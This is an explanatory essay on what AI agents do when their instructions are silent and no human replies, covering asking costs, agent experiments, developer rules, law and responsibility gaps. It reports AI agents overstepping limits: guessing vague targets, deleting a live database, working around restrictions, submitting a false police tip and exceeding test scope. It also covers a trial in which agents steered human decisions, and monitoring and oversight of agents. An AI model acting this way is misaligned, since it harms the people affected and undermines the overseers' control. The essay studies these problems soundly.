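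## What should an AI agent do when its instructions are silent and no one answers?

A software agent is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes a command, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. Agents usually have more time to decide than a self-driving car in traffic, and one that stops halfway through tidying a spreadsheet creates no immediate danger. But the person who could answer its question may be away all night, and some of the things that agents now look after get worse in the meantime.

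Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers at night. At two in the morning a disk is nearly full, and when it fills up in about 40 minutes, the company's online shop will stop taking orders. Its instructions are to "delete the old backups when space runs low". The agent finds two sets, one from a test system and one that may be the only copy of last year's customer records. It messages the engineer on call, who doesn't reply.

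### How an agent hands over a decision

Some agents must ask before any command of a certain kind, such as a deletion, while others ask only when the model judges that it lacks information. A fixed rule is more dependable because the model doesn't have to notice that the instruction is ambiguous, but it also produces many requests that need no thought. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may be correct, but someone who approves nearly everything has little reason to keep reading the prompts.

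The agent then has to wait without losing its work. The program saves the conversation, the results so far and the command that needs approval, so the agent can continue hours later or after a restart.

The request should give the engineer enough information to make a decision at two in the morning, which "May I run this command?" does not. It should describe both sets of backups, what deleting each would destroy, when the disk will fill up and what the agent will do if nobody replies. The last item is easy to leave out, and the agent can include it only if someone has chosen a default.

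When a reply comes, the agent resumes from the saved state, but the servers may have changed since it was saved. If the engineer writes "delete the test ones" at 2:35, the agent should check that those files are still the test backups before deleting them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate policy engine can interrupt an agent at seven points, from forming a plan to recording the result. The design includes six kinds of interruption, which might apply to the full disk as follows.

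- **Pause:** the agent stops before the deletion.
- **Escalate:** the engineer gets the decision.
- **Narrow:** the agent loses its permission to delete but can still read files.
- **Modify:** the command changes from deleting the backups to moving them.
- **Defer:** the deletion waits until a second copy exists.
- **Rollback:** the system restores files that the agent has already deleted.

Four of these could help without anyone being awake, which makes the list more useful than a choice between "allow" and "deny".

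Tallam's design also fails closed, meaning an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. That protects the customer records if the engineer never replies, but the disk keeps filling up. Even with the command blocked, somebody still has to decide who gets the request next, how long the agent keeps the task open, and what it does with half-finished work. The backup recipient that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would settle only the first of these.

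Approval can arrive too late for the agent to act on it. In Tallam's design, an agent can use only permissions that have not expired, so if an engineer approves the deletion in the morning, the agent might no longer have permission to carry it out.

In Tallam's tests, the core of the policy engine reached a decision in less than ten microseconds, so the engineer will always be slower. Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system with live agents.

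### When is asking worth it?

Whether an agent should ask depends on how likely a timely reply is and what happens without one. Let q be the probability that a reply comes in time. Then:

cost of asking = q × (loss with a human decision, including delay) + (1 − q) × (loss under the default action)

Suppose the engineer replies in time on half of all nights, so q = 0.5. A human decision costs 3 units on average. Letting the agent act alone costs 10, because it sometimes deletes the wrong backups. Stopping by default costs 4 on a quiet night, when the shop loses a few orders, and 40 on the night of a big sale.

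quiet night: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5

sale night: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 40 = 21.5

Asking is much better than acting alone on the quiet night. On the sale night, asking costs more than twice as much as acting alone, even though the engineer is just as likely to reply and decides just as well. How well asking works therefore depends on what happens by default when no one replies.

The company could try to raise q instead. With a default that costs 40, asking beats acting alone only if

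q > (40 − 10) ÷ (40 − 3) ≈ 0.81

A second engineer who also replies half the time, independently of the first, would raise q to 0.75 and lower the cost of asking to 12.25, which is still worse than acting alone. A third would lower it to about 7.6. Adding a line to the instructions that lets the agent rent extra storage until morning might help more than adding both engineers, if it brought the cost of the default back down to 4.

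An agent can also ask, wait a while and, if no one replies, do what it would have done anyway. If waiting adds 1 unit to the loss from acting alone, the expected loss from asking is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 11 = 7, compared with 10 from acting at once. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a reply is above one in eight. The very bad result on the sale night arises only if the agent must do nothing without a reply, or if it is too late to act once the wait is over. This is a good reason to ask early, while the disk still has space.

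The drawback is that the agent then treats silence as permission. The 10 is an average that includes nights when the customer records disappear for good, and the agent is asking because it can't tell whether this is one of them. So the company should decide in advance which actions an agent may take when nobody replies. It could reasonably let the agent move files, but not delete the only copy of something.

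Real agents don't have reliable numbers to put into the formula. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with details missing, concludes that current agents have no robust way to ask only when the information is worth the interruption. It also doesn't quantify the burden of interrupting someone. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures a question's value by how far the exchange shifts the model's probabilities towards what the user wanted. That requires knowing what the user wanted, so it suits training better than live decisions. A company can at least estimate q from its own records of requests and replies.

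### Do agents ask, stop or guess?

Ji and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on this question, published in July 2026. They wrote 69 everyday software team tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, silencing an alert or restarting a service, and based each one on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Each task came in 32 versions. The situation and the correct action stayed the same, but the wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared live one. The vaguest requests might refer to "the old one" when several things fitted that description.

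The agents worked in sealed containers, and nobody approved their commands. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to. A language model sorted the runs in which the agent took no action into questions, refusals and other stops, and its labels agreed well with a human checker's.

| Agent software and model | Asked | Acted | Crossed a boundary |
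|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 48.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 47.7% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 48.1% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 57.5% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 83.0% | 46.3% |

These are shares of all runs. The agent crossed a boundary in between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the runs in which it acted. Outright refusals never exceeded 2.5 per cent.

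Most of the failures came from vague targets. When the instruction named one exact target, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6 per cent, and three-quarters of the actions hit the wrong target. The agents could run the commands, but they picked a plausible target from the context without checking it.

The agents also asked more often as the target became vaguer, but the stakes made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 per cent when it would affect a shared live system. In terms of the asking rule, they responded to the chance of being wrong but hardly at all to the harm a mistake would do. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask ("which branch?"), while a dangerous system raises the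 stakes without giving the agent a particular fact to ask about.

The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex has a built-in way to ask the user questions. In OpenCode, the same model more often stopped after a plan or a dry run without asking a question that anyone could answer. A company might therefore be able to get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

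The experiment has limits. Ji and colleagues accepted only one correct action per task, so they may have marked down a few sensible alternatives. The models they tested are not among the strongest available today. Each run stopped when the agent asked a question, so the results don't show whether a reply would have led to the right action, or what the agent would have done after an hour without one.

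Similar failures have happened outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that car-rental businesses relied on for software. An agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a staging environment, a copy used for testing. Its instructions did not confine it to that copy, and it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it.

In other experiments, too, agents ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them, and another in which ten models all asked too little, a problem that grew worse as the conversation went on. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs tasks on which an agent should hold back with similar ones on which it should act. This is a fairer test than using only vague tasks, on which an agent could do well by asking about everything.

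Telling a model to ask more can make it ask too much. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a small model with one reward for asking when the query was ambiguous and another if the user's reply made the correct answer more likely. It then outperformed the strongest rival method on three sets of questions about tables, passages and general knowledge. It isn't clear how well this would carry over to much riskier actions than looking up an answer, such as deleting a database.

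An agent can also state an assumption and proceed, rather than ask or guess silently. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, lists this as one of three responses to vague requests, along with asking and showing no awareness of the problem. Stating an assumption works well for a report because the reader can see it and ask for another version. For the backups, a note saying "I assumed you meant the customer records" would come too late.

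### What rules do developers give their models?

A model's developer has usually trained it towards a written standard that covers cases the user never mentioned, so the model has guidance beyond the instructions for the task.

When a request is unclear, OpenAI's Model Spec tells the model to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. This is close to the asking rule, but it leaves out the chance that no one answers. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has also required agents to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which includes the side effects they may cause and when they must pause for approval. Each scope needs a shutdown timer or something similar, so if no one renews the scope, the agent must eventually stop.

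Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves more to judgement. If the instructions from the business deploying Claude don't cover a situation, Claude should lean towards being helpful within their spirit. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, and should make its choices easy to see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If Claude can't do a task as specified, it should report that rather than get round a safeguard.

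Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

In the full-disk case, the constitution would probably lead an agent to message the engineer and move some files in the meantime. Under the Model Spec, the agent's response would depend on the agreed scope. If that required approval for any change to the backups, the agent would wait, and the shop would stop taking orders. Microsoft's draft is clearest about conflicts between the task and a restriction, but here the instruction permits deletion without specifying which files, so no restriction forces the agent to stop.

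The three documents mostly agree, and none would support deleting what may be the only copy of the customer records based on a guess. But a developer writing for millions of users can't know how much an hour without orders costs this particular shop, so the shop has to work that out and tell the agent.

### When agents carry on instead of stopping

Written standards also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models took actions on real websites that they should not have taken. Anthropic calls most of these "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping", as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The constitution tells Claude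 to avoid this behaviour.

In most of these cases, the restriction had already settled the matter and the model could have stopped, so there was no decision vacuum. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

In one case, though, the instructions were silent. On 18 July, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the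 description near the scene, although the page gave no description.

The tip shows the problem with treating whatever a list doesn't forbid as permitted. A person hired to try out web pages would know not to invent a witness statement, just as the box carrier in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example knows to walk round the vase. A longer list would have stopped this tip, but the next page might have had a booking system or a petition that it didn't cover. For an unattended test on random pages, a better default would be to send nothing that another person might act on.

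The asking rule wouldn't have helped, because nothing suggests that the model recognised that there was a question to ask. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

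Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday use. The runs still show the risk of relying on the model to recognise where a test ends.

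### Which decisions do AI companies reserve for people?

The companies that build these models also use them for their own research. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, examine how far this has gone. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models and the systems that monitor them. They use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents. The handoff would be complete once no person directs, carries out, reviews or approves any of the research.

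Anthropic reports that agents led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means agents did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. Pistillo and colleagues find that decisions have moved to agents more slowly than other work. People still set the main research directions and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

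Waiting for people to respond creates pressure to hand more decisions to agents. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. As agents speed up everything else, human approvals account for a growing share of the delay.

Pistillo and colleagues could not determine which decisions the companies intend to reserve for humans however capable the agents become. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for "certain decisions", without specifying them. The paper relies on what the companies choose to publish, so they may have private lists. Pistillo and colleagues want them to disclose such lists, along with every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. The decisions they suggest reserving include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of agents.

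A list would establish who has authority, but the person who approves a decision may not really be making it. As evidence, Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour one option chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

#### Where the 86 per cent comes from

The figure comes from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic. Fifty professional analysts each used Claude Code to analyse a dataset and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. They had to make four decisions about the analysis, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

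The analysts agreed with the agent 86 per cent of the time on the four analytical decisions. They would have agreed about half the time if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative.

The figure excludes the final recommendation, where the agent's preference made a difference of only 17 points, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions shaped that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

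Afterwards the analysts correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. But when they had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent, so an auditor reading those justifications would have seen little sign of its influence.

Both options in the trial were always defensible, so following the agent was never a mistake, and it saved effort. The 86 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often people approve bad proposals. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the study, notes that the choice between reasonable options often depends on the experience and values of the person deciding. Those were missing when people followed the agent, so the trial is directly relevant to a company that reserves a decision because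 it wants human values in it. If the company wants a person to catch errors, the relevant test is one that Pistillo and colleagues propose, which involves mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones people reject. They know of no published test of this kind on the people who review flagged agent activity at AI companies.

The result also affects the asking rule, because the loss of 3 assumed that the engineer would think about the question. If half the engineers who reply approve whatever the agent suggests, the average loss with a human decision rises to at least 6.5, so asking is worth less.

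#### What happens if the person doesn't reply?

A reserved decision also needs a default for when nobody replies, and the right default depends on the decision. If an agent asks to release a new model, waiting is a good default because the company only loses some time. But Pistillo and colleagues also include shutting down agents among the decisions that a company might reserve for people, and if nobody replies to that request, the agent keeps running.

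In one reported case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Even with someone available, OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. In a large incident, reviewers would face the same shortage of time as Waymo's assistants. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's reported pace of about 50 human reviews a week, though they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency.

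It would be safer to let an automatic monitor pause a run but let only a person restart it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that letting AI agents stop work is a form of handoff, and they want companies to report it separately. A faulty or misaligned monitor could also hold up safety research. Limiting the monitor to pauses would reduce that risk, because a person could undo a mistaken pause. If nobody replied, the run would stay paused, losing some computing time and delaying the research.

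## Who is answerable when no one was assigned?

AI companies mostly choose for themselves which decisions to reserve for people and what happens if nobody replies. In some other fields, governments have begun to require that someone settle this in advance. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the US Department of Defense all have such rules, although most of the European and British ones do not apply yet.

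### The EU's duty to assign a person

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or rank emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 14* currently requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output, and use a button or similar control to halt it "in a safe state".

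The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

This comes close to requiring that an overseer have both authority and capacity, but capacity includes time, which neither article mentions. Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls and has one trained supervisor on the night shift who may change the order. While she spends 20 minutes on a difficult call, the software ranks a stroke patient last. The service has assigned a competent person with authority. The patient's lawyer could argue that "necessary support" includes a second supervisor, or that the service ignored a staffing limit in the provider's instructions, which Article 26 requires it to follow. The service could reply that the same article leaves it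 free to organise its own resources. Since neither article requires a backup, a deadline or a maximum number of cases per overseer, the result would be hard to predict.

Article 14 adds little here because it concerns whether a system's design allows people to oversee it. A system with a stop button may still run all night with nobody there to watch it or press the button.

The articles do set one clear default for when nobody decides. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If nobody is available to confirm the match, nothing should happen to the person. But EU or national law can waive the double check for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could do great harm.

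Many companies may not have considered these questions yet. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not who is available to make decisions overnight.

They have more time than they expected. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October. By October only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out, so a later one could still cover staffing.

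Neither article applies directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle law.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if a self-driving car needs someone in the driving seat, that person is the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. According to the government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the user-in-charge must stay awake and fit to drive but may look at the car's built-in screen instead of the road.

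When the car needs the person to drive, it issues a transition demand with a time limit. Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives until the time runs out, and in some cases afterwards. The Act doesn't fix the limit, so the examples below assume ten seconds, the minimum in UN Regulation 157.

| Seconds after the demand | What happens | Can the person be convicted for the driving? |
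|---|---|---|
| 6 | The car breaks the speed limit while the person is still reading | No |
| 9 | The person takes over and hits something that the car had left no careful driver able to avoid | No |
| 9 | The person takes over and causes a crash by swerving carelessly | Yes |
| 12 | Nobody has taken over, and the car drifts into the next lane instead of dealing safely with that | No |
| 12 | Nobody has taken over, and the car stops as its authorisation requires, but where stopping is an offence | Possibly, because the immunity has ended |

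The Act covers an absent driver fairly well. Ministers must set requirements designed to make the car respond safely when a person does not take over, and that person is not answerable if the car fails to respond safely. A defendant only has to produce enough evidence of such a failure to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the failure beyond reasonable doubt.

Cars without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator, who has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Anyone who uses a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence, unless the vehicle is authorised for this and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

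That is a strong duty to assign somebody, but "oversees" has a technical meaning. An operator oversees a journey if the licensing rules impose requirements on the operator for that journey, whether or not anyone is on duty. If all of a company's assistants went home at midnight, the company might well break its licence conditions, but on a plain reading it would not commit the offence of running a vehicle without oversight.

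How well the Act deals with absent or overloaded assistants will depend on licence conditions that ministers have not yet written. The call for evidence covered assistants' working hours and what should determine how many vehicles each may support at once. It closed on 5 March 2026, and the government had not responded by 28 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

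Much of the rest of the Act has also yet to take effect. A permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026, but the government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. Consultation on a draft ended in September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. Until the first authorisation, nobody can be a user-in-charge or benefit from the immunity. London's first robotaxis, which Wayve runs with Uber, operate under ordinary private-hire licences rather than the new permits. Those licences legally require a human driver, as Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

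### When a weapon gets no reply

The US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that the directive avoids the word "control", which might imply that a person has to direct the weapon constantly. People exercise much of the human judgment when they design and test the weapons.

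The directive is clearer than the EU's articles about what happens if nobody answers. If a weapon cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions, it should end the attack or seek more input before continuing. If nobody answers, it therefore does not continue. The 2012 text also bars semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets themselves when they lose communications. The department kept the instruction to stop or ask when it revised the directive in 2023.

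Stopping protects people whom the weapon might have hit by mistake, but it can leave soldiers undefended. The directive allows for this in one situation, when an enemy fires too many missiles at a ship or base for people to handle one by one. A supervised defensive system may then select and engage the targets itself, provided they are not people. This resembles letting a robotaxi cross a dark junction without asking, because somebody has approved the response in advance for a known kind of surge.

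In international talks, a US delegation said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's suggestions would be exercising little judgment, if any. But the directive does not limit how many approvals one operator may handle. California sets a time within which robotaxi companies must answer officials' calls, but none of the EU, UK or US military rules yet sets a time within which a person must answer.

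### Is there a responsibility gap?

A duty to assign someone to decide makes it easier to know whom to blame if no one is assigned. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if no one had such a duty, or if everyone fulfilled their duties.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, and that control requires being able to predict what the machine will do. A machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could foresee. Matthias concluded that it would then be unfair to hold either of them responsible for the result.

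Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not have predicted its choice, and the officer who launched it gave no such order. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a just war requires someone to answer for deaths like these, so he thinks armies should not use such weapons.

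Others doubt that learning machines create a special problem. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He thinks a superior can be responsible because they are in command. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard points out that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including asking for reasons, imposing a penalty and correcting future behaviour. He adds that people can adapt these practices to new technology. Peter Königs (2022) wants those who believe in responsibility gaps to explain exactly when the gaps occur and why they would be so bad.

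The delivery company in the flood example sent its robots out at night knowing that nobody would answer their requests for help. In the original story, the robot locked its wheels. Even Matthias would have little reason to see a responsibility gap there, since the software did what its engineers had programmed it to do and the company could easily have predicted that a request would go unanswered.

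Now suppose the robot has a learned controller. After waiting two minutes for a reply, it steers into traffic in a way nobody could have predicted, and a motorcyclist is hurt. On Matthias's view, nobody had enough control over that manoeuvre to answer for it.

The sceptics have the stronger argument in this case. Suppose the company has 200 robots and each asks for help once every 50 nights, always after the help line has closed. That makes four unanswered requests a night, or 1,460 a year. If one in 500 ends in an injury, the company should expect about three injuries a year. It cannot predict which robot will injure someone or how, but people still blame a driver who skids on worn tyres, even though the driver could not have predicted on which bend it would happen.

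The comparison fails if a reply would have made no difference. If the robot had swerved into traffic without asking for help, a staffed help line would not have prevented the crash, so closing the line would be a poor reason to blame the company for this injury. A company that leaves its help line empty should be blamed for the harms that an answer could have prevented, including ones whose details nobody foresaw.

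The dispute is harder to settle if the company took every reasonable precaution and the controller still did something unforeseeable. Matthias would see a responsibility gap. A sceptic can call it an accident, like a healthy tree falling in a freak storm, and let insurance pay the motorcyclist. That answer will probably satisfy people who see a machine's output as more like a natural event, but not those who think a harmful choice always calls for someone to blame.

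Some of the disagreement also comes from using "responsibility" to mean different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, and the company's case turns out differently for each.

| Gap | What is missing | In the company's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Probably no gap, because the company knew that nobody would answer |
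| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others why it happened | A gap if nobody can work out why the controller swerved |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its part to citizens | A gap if the city approved the robots through a process it cannot explain |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and are able and motivated to meet them | A gap if no employee regarded night cover as their job |

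A gap in active responsibility most closely resembles a decision vacuum because it exists before any harm is done, and blaming the company afterwards does not close it.

### A theorem about who could have prevented it

Blaming "the company" also leaves open who inside it should be answerable. Perhaps a manager closed the help line at midnight because she thought the robots had a safe default, while the engineers wrote no default because they thought the line stayed open. Both decisions were reasonable given what they each believed.

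Naumov and Tao's *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) studies a problem of this kind with a mathematical model that treats a group decision as a tree. At each branching point, people's actions determine which branch the process follows, and every path ends in "yes" or "no". A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path taken, they had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. The responsibility gap is the set of outcomes for which no single person is responsible.

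Their main example is the launch of an American Minuteman II nuclear missile. The president must authorise it. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person cannot turn both.

- **The missile is launched.** All three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it alone.
- **The president does not authorise a launch.** Nobody is responsible for the failure to launch. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused.
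- **The president authorises it, but an officer does not turn a key.** Again nobody is responsible. Even an officer who refused could not have guaranteed a launch, because the other might have refused too.

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, a president who decides against a launch is not responsible for the missile staying in its silo. This sounds odd, and they accept that the president is responsible in another sense, by seeing to it that no launch takes place. Their definition covers only the power to have brought about the opposite.

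They prove that a process has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that on every path there is a point where one person can guarantee a "yes" or a "no", whichever they choose. It can be a different person on each path. In another of their examples, a dean may decide alone or pass a question to a committee of three that votes in secret. No committee member can settle the vote alone, but the dean could have settled the question, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides.

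One half of the theorem is easy to see. If someone could have guaranteed either outcome, they could have prevented the one that happened.

For the other half, suppose a path has no such person, and that at the first point where anyone can guarantee an outcome, Ana can guarantee "no" but not "yes". Ana can steer towards "no", and the others can act so that she never gains the power to guarantee "yes". Nobody else can gain that power while Ana can force a "no". If they all do so, the process ends in a "no" that nobody could have prevented at any point, which is a gap.

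The theorem assumes that there are only two possible outcomes and that everyone knows what has happened so far. It fails with a third outcome, because a person may be able to rule out any one outcome without being able to guarantee any. The robot on the traffic island had three options (forward, back or stay), so the theorem applies only if these can be reduced to two outcomes, such as getting off the road in time or not.

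Incomplete knowledge weakens the result. If Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob picks one, he could have picked the other, but he could not have known which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore count a person as responsible only if that person knew how to prevent the outcome. Having someone on every path who knows how to guarantee either outcome is still enough to rule out a gap, but it is no longer necessary. The manager and the engineers were in much the same position as Bob, because each lacked a fact that the other had.

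The model also has no clock, so whether there is a gap depends on where the tree begins. If it begins at ten past two, with the director asleep and the guard forbidden to move robots, nobody can get the robot off the road, and there is a gap. If it begins the previous afternoon, the director could have kept the robots in the depot that night and so is responsible for the robot being stranded. The theorem can identify someone who should answer for a decision vacuum, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone could have acted during it.

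A gap in responsibility is not always a design fault, either. The two-key rule makes it hard for one officer to start a nuclear war, but it also means that sometimes nobody is answerable when a missile isn't launched. Most people would presumably accept that tradeoff.

### Blaming the nearest person

People looking for someone to blame may also choose the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447.

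Prosecutors charged Uber's operator in Tempe but not the company. This fits the pattern only partly because, although Uber had removed safeguards, the operator could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe by watching the road.

A clearer case is the software reviewer in Romanchuk and Bondar's 2026 paper on the responsibility vacuum. In the earlier example, she receives 96 changes a day from AI agents and has time to understand 24. If her name goes on all 96 and one of the changes she didn't have time to understand brings down a hospital's booking system, it will look from the log as if she approved the fault. The log won't show that her employer decided how many changes she would get.

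Even people with time to think can end up in this position. The professional analysts in Anthropic's 2026 trial mostly followed their AI agent and seldom mentioned it when they justified their choices. If one of those choices had gone badly, an investigator who relied on the written record would have seen the analyst's part but not the agent's. It would still be fair to hold the analysts partly responsible, because they could have chosen the other option at any time and so had far more control than Elish's operators.

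The usual reply is that a named owner is still better than none, and naming one does have advantages. Someone who knows she will have to answer for the robots has a reason to ask who is covering the night shift. An injured motorcyclist knows whom to contact, and investigators have somewhere to start.

The benefits of naming an owner depend on what the owner is allowed to do. A reviewer who may leave 72 changes unapproved until someone has time for them can prevent the harm she answers for. Without that right, she can only complain, and naming her may make matters worse if managers stop worrying about the workload because someone is now answerable for it.

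EU and UK law partly protect such people. Article 26 places the duty to assign competent oversight on the deployer, so an overloaded supervisor does not break it by missing something. The British immunity protects a driver who takes over too late to avoid a crash the car has made inevitable. A British operator must also have good financial standing, which an individual assistant paid by the hour would struggle to show. If regulations require a company to name an individual as responsible for the information it gives the government, they must ensure the company gets that person's consent.

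Requiring consent would be a good rule for night supervisors too. The delivery company could name a supervisor and let her keep the robots in the depot whenever the help line has no staff. She would then be answerable for a decision she can make at midnight with all the facts. If the company wanted the robots out regardless, she could fairly refuse the job.
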